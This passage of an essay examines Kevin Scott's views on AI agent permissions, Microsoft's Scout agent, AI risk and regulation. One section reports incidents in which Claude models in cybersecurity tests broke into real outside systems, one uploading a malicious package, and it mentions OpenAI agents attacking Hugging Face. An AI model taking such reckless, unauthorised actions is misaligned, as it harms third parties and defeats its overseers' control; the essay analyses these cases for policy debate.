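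Permissions also work only if people read what they approve. A user will soon click "yes" from habit if an agent asks about every small step, and she will have little idea of what she has agreed to if it asks for broad access at the start. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read private files and post on websites, for example, could leak the files.

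Scott's enthusiasm for MCP is hard to reconcile with his caution about plug-ins in 2023. Microsoft had begun with its own plug-ins and those of its partners, whereas MCP lets anybody offer a service to agents, and Scott praised this "permissionless innovation". When Dan Shipper of Every asked about the protocol's security, Scott said he did not know exactly what the right model was, but he thought MCP was so simple that its users could settle the question fairly easily. He may be right, but simplicity also helps a standard spread before anyone has settled how to secure it.

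He said people did not have to choose between openness and security, and suggested that an agent might guard its owner's accounts. That morning he had received a flurry of emails about changes to the security settings on his wife's account. He texted her instead of emailing, in case an intruder was reading her email, and she confirmed she was making the changes herself. An agent with access to several channels could run the same check, but an intruder who took control of it would gain access to all of those channels.

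Scott sounded more cautious in a talk on 1 June 2026, *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality*. He said that being able to build autonomous systems does not mean people will be able to trust them. He expected regulation to always require human oversight of many tasks, and called autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream" for those. For other tasks, he said nobody will hand over work to be done fully autonomously until developers build software that does complex work correctly and in line with the user's interests and values.

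The last claim is doubtful. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice often enough to lower their scores, and many people rushed to try OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, at the start of 2026. People often trust software before it has proved reliable, so customers' distrust may come too late to hold a company back.

Scott also said in the talk that models improve fastest where software can test their output automatically. A developer can compile a program and run tests on it without reading every line. Scott was explaining why AI had advanced so quickly in coding, but automatic tests also make the product safer to use, and they are a better substitute for human checking. A separate program could compare the date on the train ticket with the date in the calendar and stop the purchase if they differ. It would be much harder to write a test for whether an email to a grieving client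 strikes the right tone, so the user still has to read drafts like that.

### Microsoft's agents in 2026

The day after Scott's talk, Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an "always-on personal agent". *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as the first of a new category that the company calls Autopilots. Scout runs in the background and acts under its own identity, within permissions and policies that users and their organisations set. This is close to what Scott had outlined to Every a year earlier.

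Business Chief's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams* (2026) describes how Scout clears scheduling conflicts, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished tasks while its user is away from the desk. Microsoft built it on OpenClaw. Omar Shahine, the executive in charge, said the whole point of a personal assistant is that it works when you do not. If Scott was right that the name Copilot would lead developers to think about helping a person, the name Autopilot may lead them away from that idea.

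The company has been careful with access, though. It offered a desktop app to subscribers of one early-access programme, planned a waiting list for businesses from the last quarter of 2026, and did not expect a public beta before mid-2027. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Nadella claps back at claims Microsoft wants AI‑dependent users* that Nadella also rejected the charge that Microsoft wanted to use Scout to make people addicted to AI.

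In June, Nadella said that companies should give agents identities and treat them more like human employees (Okemwa, 2026, *You need to give them identities*). By October he was more cautious. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports his view that an advanced model is like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

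The comparison fits Scott's permissions well. A company limits which accounts a payroll clerk can open, keeps records, and asks a second person to approve large payments, but it does not watch her every keystroke. However, a thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake on the same morning, while a clerk makes her mistakes one at a time. Being able to stop an agent mid-task also helps only if somebody notices a problem in time, and Scout's main appeal is that it works while its user is not watching.

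Microsoft went further in the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct it published for its own models in September 2026. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, had already promised "humanist" systems that would be subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

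The ranking is much closer to a principle than anything in Scott's case for copilots, because it still applies when models become more reliable. The draft code has had little effect so far. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other developers' models, which many of Microsoft's products run on.

If the only Friday train cost more than its £100 limit, a model that followed the code would report that it could not book, rather than split the fare into two payments to get around the limit. But it would still buy the Saturday ticket if it had misread the date.

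## Which risks deserve attention, and what regulation should do

A mistaken Saturday ticket costs somebody £60. Scott has also talked about the worst things AI might do, and in May 2023 he ranked them below some problems that already exist. His argument had three steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will not arrive by accident.
2. The extreme scenarios require many leaps of faith.
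3. Climate change and ageing populations therefore deserve more attention.

The claim about accidents is reassuring because a project that takes years of deliberate work gives people many chances to stop it. The leaps of faith matter because their probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance, its probability is under 2%. If each has an 80% chance, its probability is about 26%. A long list of steps therefore proves little without an estimate of how likely each one is.

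A low probability is not enough reason to rank AI risk low either. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would put AI near the top of most lists of risks. To rank it lower, Scott needs a much smaller probability or a reason to distrust this kind of calculation. He could fairly say that nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so the result depends on the probability people assume.

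The third step also assumes that worry about AI takes something away from other problems. Scott gave some support for this in *Going Full Send on AI* (Guo, 2023), an episode of the podcast No Priors. He expected an ageing population to burden healthcare much more heavily and thought AI could relieve some of that burden, so fear that slowed AI down would delay that relief. He also wanted newspapers to write more about benefits such as a free personal tutor for every student. "Pessimism doesn't get you to optimistic outcomes," he said. His own "blast radius" argument is a counterexample, since it starts from the pessimistic assumption that every release has undiscovered faults.

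### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) gives the full text.

Scott signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) mentioned him the day the statement was released. The center verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

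In the same month, Scott said that extreme scenarios need many leaps of faith and signed a statement that puts the most extreme one, extinction, beside nuclear war. He does not appear to have explained this in public. The statement never mentions superintelligence, so he could doubt that superintelligence is near and still fear that terrorists will use a much weaker model to design a virus. He may also think extinction is unlikely but still worth a serious effort to prevent, as most people think about nuclear war. He may also have signed to encourage debate, which was the statement's purpose according to its preamble.

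All of these are possible, and the second fits his words best. But it weakens his ranking. If an unlikely catastrophe can deserve global priority, the leaps of faith are not a good reason to pay it less attention.

Bill McKibben, a prominent climate campaigner, signed too. When Fortune asked him about the risk of drawing attention away from the climate emergency, he answered that he had "watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago". He evidently thought the two warnings reinforced each other.

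### What the 2026 test incidents change

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

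The incidents do not refute Scott's claim, which was about superintelligence, not accidents of this kind, but they do make it less comforting. Anthropic trained these models on purpose, yet they reached real systems by accident. A company could also build a superintelligence on purpose and lose control of it through an equally ordinary mistake.

A company might also not know what its models can do, which is why the joint review with OpenAI looks for new abilities. If models improve gradually, one could pass the point Scott had in mind before anybody checked.

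Speaking as a citizen rather than as Microsoft's technology chief, he also said on No Priors that he was not worried that the other leading AI companies would do something unsafe. The incidents count more directly against that statement. By September 2026, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) had also mentioned an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### From face recognition to AI in general

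Scott's public remarks on regulation began with face recognition. In January 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked Microsoft and its competitors not to sell the technology to governments. That week Scott told VentureBeat that he was usually "cautiously optimistic". He said that governments should not use face recognition to oppress people and that nobody should use it to discriminate illegally, but he believed that people put most tools to good use. He gave the example of a hospital ward with two nurses for all its recovering patients, where a camera system could show the nurses who was walking too much or too little.

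He sounded more careful by the middle of that year. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said Microsoft wanted government to decide through a democratic process which uses to forbid. San Francisco had recently banned its own agencies from using face recognition. Scott thought the ban might be a little too broad, but said he would personally rather be overly cautious until there was a reasonable legal framework.

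In May 2022 Scott told Tech Brew that there should be external regulation of AI in general. He said that the European Commission's draft AI law had some "super-thoughtful elements", though he did not name them. He also wanted many different groups to have a say in which benefits a law should encourage and which harms it should reduce.

A year later, on No Priors, he compared AI to electricity, saying that society wants the technology to develop but also wants safe generators, a coordinated grid and wiring that does not burn houses down. He told technology companies not to treat regulation as a nuisance, since "nobody's trying to regulate frivolous things", and urged them to agree on sensible measures before any law was in place. He thought most of the effort should go into how companies deploy AI, with separate safeguards around the largest foundation models.

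His June 2026 prediction about compulsory human oversight fits that emphasis on deployment.

### The "what" and the "how"

Scott's main argument about regulation, made in the Tech Brew interview, is that policy should focus on "the what versus the how", meaning that lawmakers should be very clear about what they want to achieve and flexible about how people achieve it. AI changes so quickly that a law full of technical detail may be out of date before it has any effect.

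San Francisco's ban applies only to facial recognition, so it would not stop an agency from identifying people by the way they walk. A rule against tracking people in public without a warrant would cover both methods and any developed later.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Scott warned about this kind of technical detail, and such details do become outdated. Suppose a dangerous ability took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. By 2026 a developer could reach the same ability with about 2 × 10^24, far below the threshold. The count also leaves out the computing that a finished model uses while it works on an answer,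 which can make the model considerably more capable.

The drafters expected some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model that falls below it. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not count. Regulators can therefore use the threshold as a simple first test of which models to examine. Scott was right that the threshold would become outdated, but a law can include both a threshold and a way to replace it.

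The Act's history also shows that a law about aims can go out of date. The Commission's original 2021 draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for models without a particular use. Lawmakers had to add some after ChatGPT became popular. Scott had praised parts of the draft six months before ChatGPT came out.

A more serious objection is that broad aims are hard to enforce. A law might require only that chatbots be safe. Scott did not think Sydney had been unsafe, though by Microsoft's own rules it arguably was. If a company and its technology chief can read the word so differently, a regulator would spend years in court over it, and honest companies would not know how to comply. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar complaint in July 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, he objected that the US government was regulating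 AI without transparent rules, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI.

Scott's own comparison with electricity offers the best reply. Electrical safety in the United States depends on a lot of "how", down to the thickness of wire that a 15-amp circuit needs. A technical body, not the legislature, works out those details in the National Electrical Code, which it revises every three years. States and cities adopt the code, and an inspector can check a house against it in an afternoon. Lawmakers could likewise put the aim of an AI law in the statute and leave the tests to a document that experts update.

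That works only if the experts finish writing the standards. The EU took much the same approach to high-risk AI systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for those systems, largely because the technical standards were late. Electricians also had decades of fires to learn from when working out how thick a wire must be, whereas nobody yet knows what comparable limits would make a chatbot safe for lonely people to talk to.

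### Marking what AI makes

In 2019 Scott told Fridman that networks could attach a signed "chain of custody" to each video or picture, so that a viewer could click and see, for instance, that it really came from the White House. Such provenance data records where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it. Microsoft helped found an industry group in 2021 to write a standard for these records. By 2023 Scott expected companies to mark AI-made content, either by convention or because the law required it.

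Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. The marks must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible, but the Act does not prescribe a technique.

The duty will do less than Scott's 2019 idea to stop determined liars. Someone who wants to fake a speech can use a model whose owner ignores the rule, or remove the mark, and viewers who have learned to look for marks may then trust the fake more. Signing the genuine speech avoids this problem because a forger cannot produce the White House's signature. But most honest videos, such as a bystander's film of a protest, will have no signature for a long time.

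### Whether rules favour large firms

Some critics suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of human extinction to get rules that would hold it back.

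Microsoft's proposals that year gave him some grounds. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure should run only in licensed data centres, and Microsoft is one of the largest data-centre companies in the world. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) supported a global licensing regime for the most advanced models. If the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $5 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $250 billion would spend 0.002% of it on them, while one with $20 million would spend a quarter.

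Rules can avoid this by applying only to the largest developers. The EU's computing threshold roughly does so, since few small companies can afford that much training. Scott's preference for regulating deployments could be harder on small firms, because thousands of them build products on other companies' models.

Scott responds to worries about concentration by arguing that large platforms and open-source work can coexist. He told Fridman that AI cannot be something that "a handful of companies" in a few cities control. On No Priors, he rejected the choice between closed and open models and said there would be "a lot of both". He had spent the previous day playing with Dolly 2.0, an open model with 12 billion parameters that ran on a single machine. But he said his biggest question about open source was how to handle responsible AI and safety, and he hoped the community would build some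 of the solutions.

This answers a question about the market more than the charge about regulation. Open models can thrive only if the law lets people publish them, and even a law that sets only aims could prevent that. For example, a law could require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, without prescribing a method, and nobody who had published a model's weights could comply. Scott faced this problem with the Turing model that Microsoft withheld, and he has not said how a law should deal with it.

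### What Microsoft asked for in 2026

Microsoft's recent proposals are much more specific than Scott's. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, describes three measures that Smith put to the BBC in October. The first is an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the company running the model and in the cloud that hosts it. The second is a legal duty to report incidents, so that people learn when an AI agent has broken into their systems. The third, which Smith called the most important, concerns whether government evaluators should approve the most advanced models before release, as inspectors certify aircraft. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

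Under these measures, victims of the Claude break-ins would have had a right to be told about them, and a company could use a brake to stop such an agent sooner once somebody noticed. Neither measure helps much if the first accident is a disaster, which is the best argument for approval before release. A brake in the cloud also would not stop a model that a criminal runs on his own computers.

Smith departs somewhat from Scott's principle, since he prescribes a device, a report and a procedure. But he does not specify how to build the brake or which tests a model must pass.

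Suleyman, the Microsoft AI chief, has focused on cooperation between companies. In September he told Fortune that the leading laboratories should coordinate and disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties", Herrera reports. He acknowledged that nobody had settled who would be neutral enough for this role or what it would involve, and he declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. In *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, Gao (2026) reports his view that people should not automatically see regulation as bad. Like Scott in 2023, he was impatient with talk of extinction, and he dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of it as "not really a helpful frame".

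Scott does not appear to have publicly endorsed Smith's or Suleyman's 2026 proposals, but he had already expressed views similar to some of them.

| Proposal | Made by | Closest public position of Scott's |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Smith | Companies should be able to limit the "blast radius" of faults (2022), with no call for a legal duty |
| Duty to report incidents to victims | Smith | None known |
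| Government approval before release | Smith | The largest models need safeguards (2023), without saying who should check them |
| Disclosure of capabilities to third parties | Suleyman | Outsiders should audit companies' responsible AI controls (2024) |
| Coordination between laboratories | Suleyman | Technology companies should agree on sensible measures before regulation arrives (2023) |
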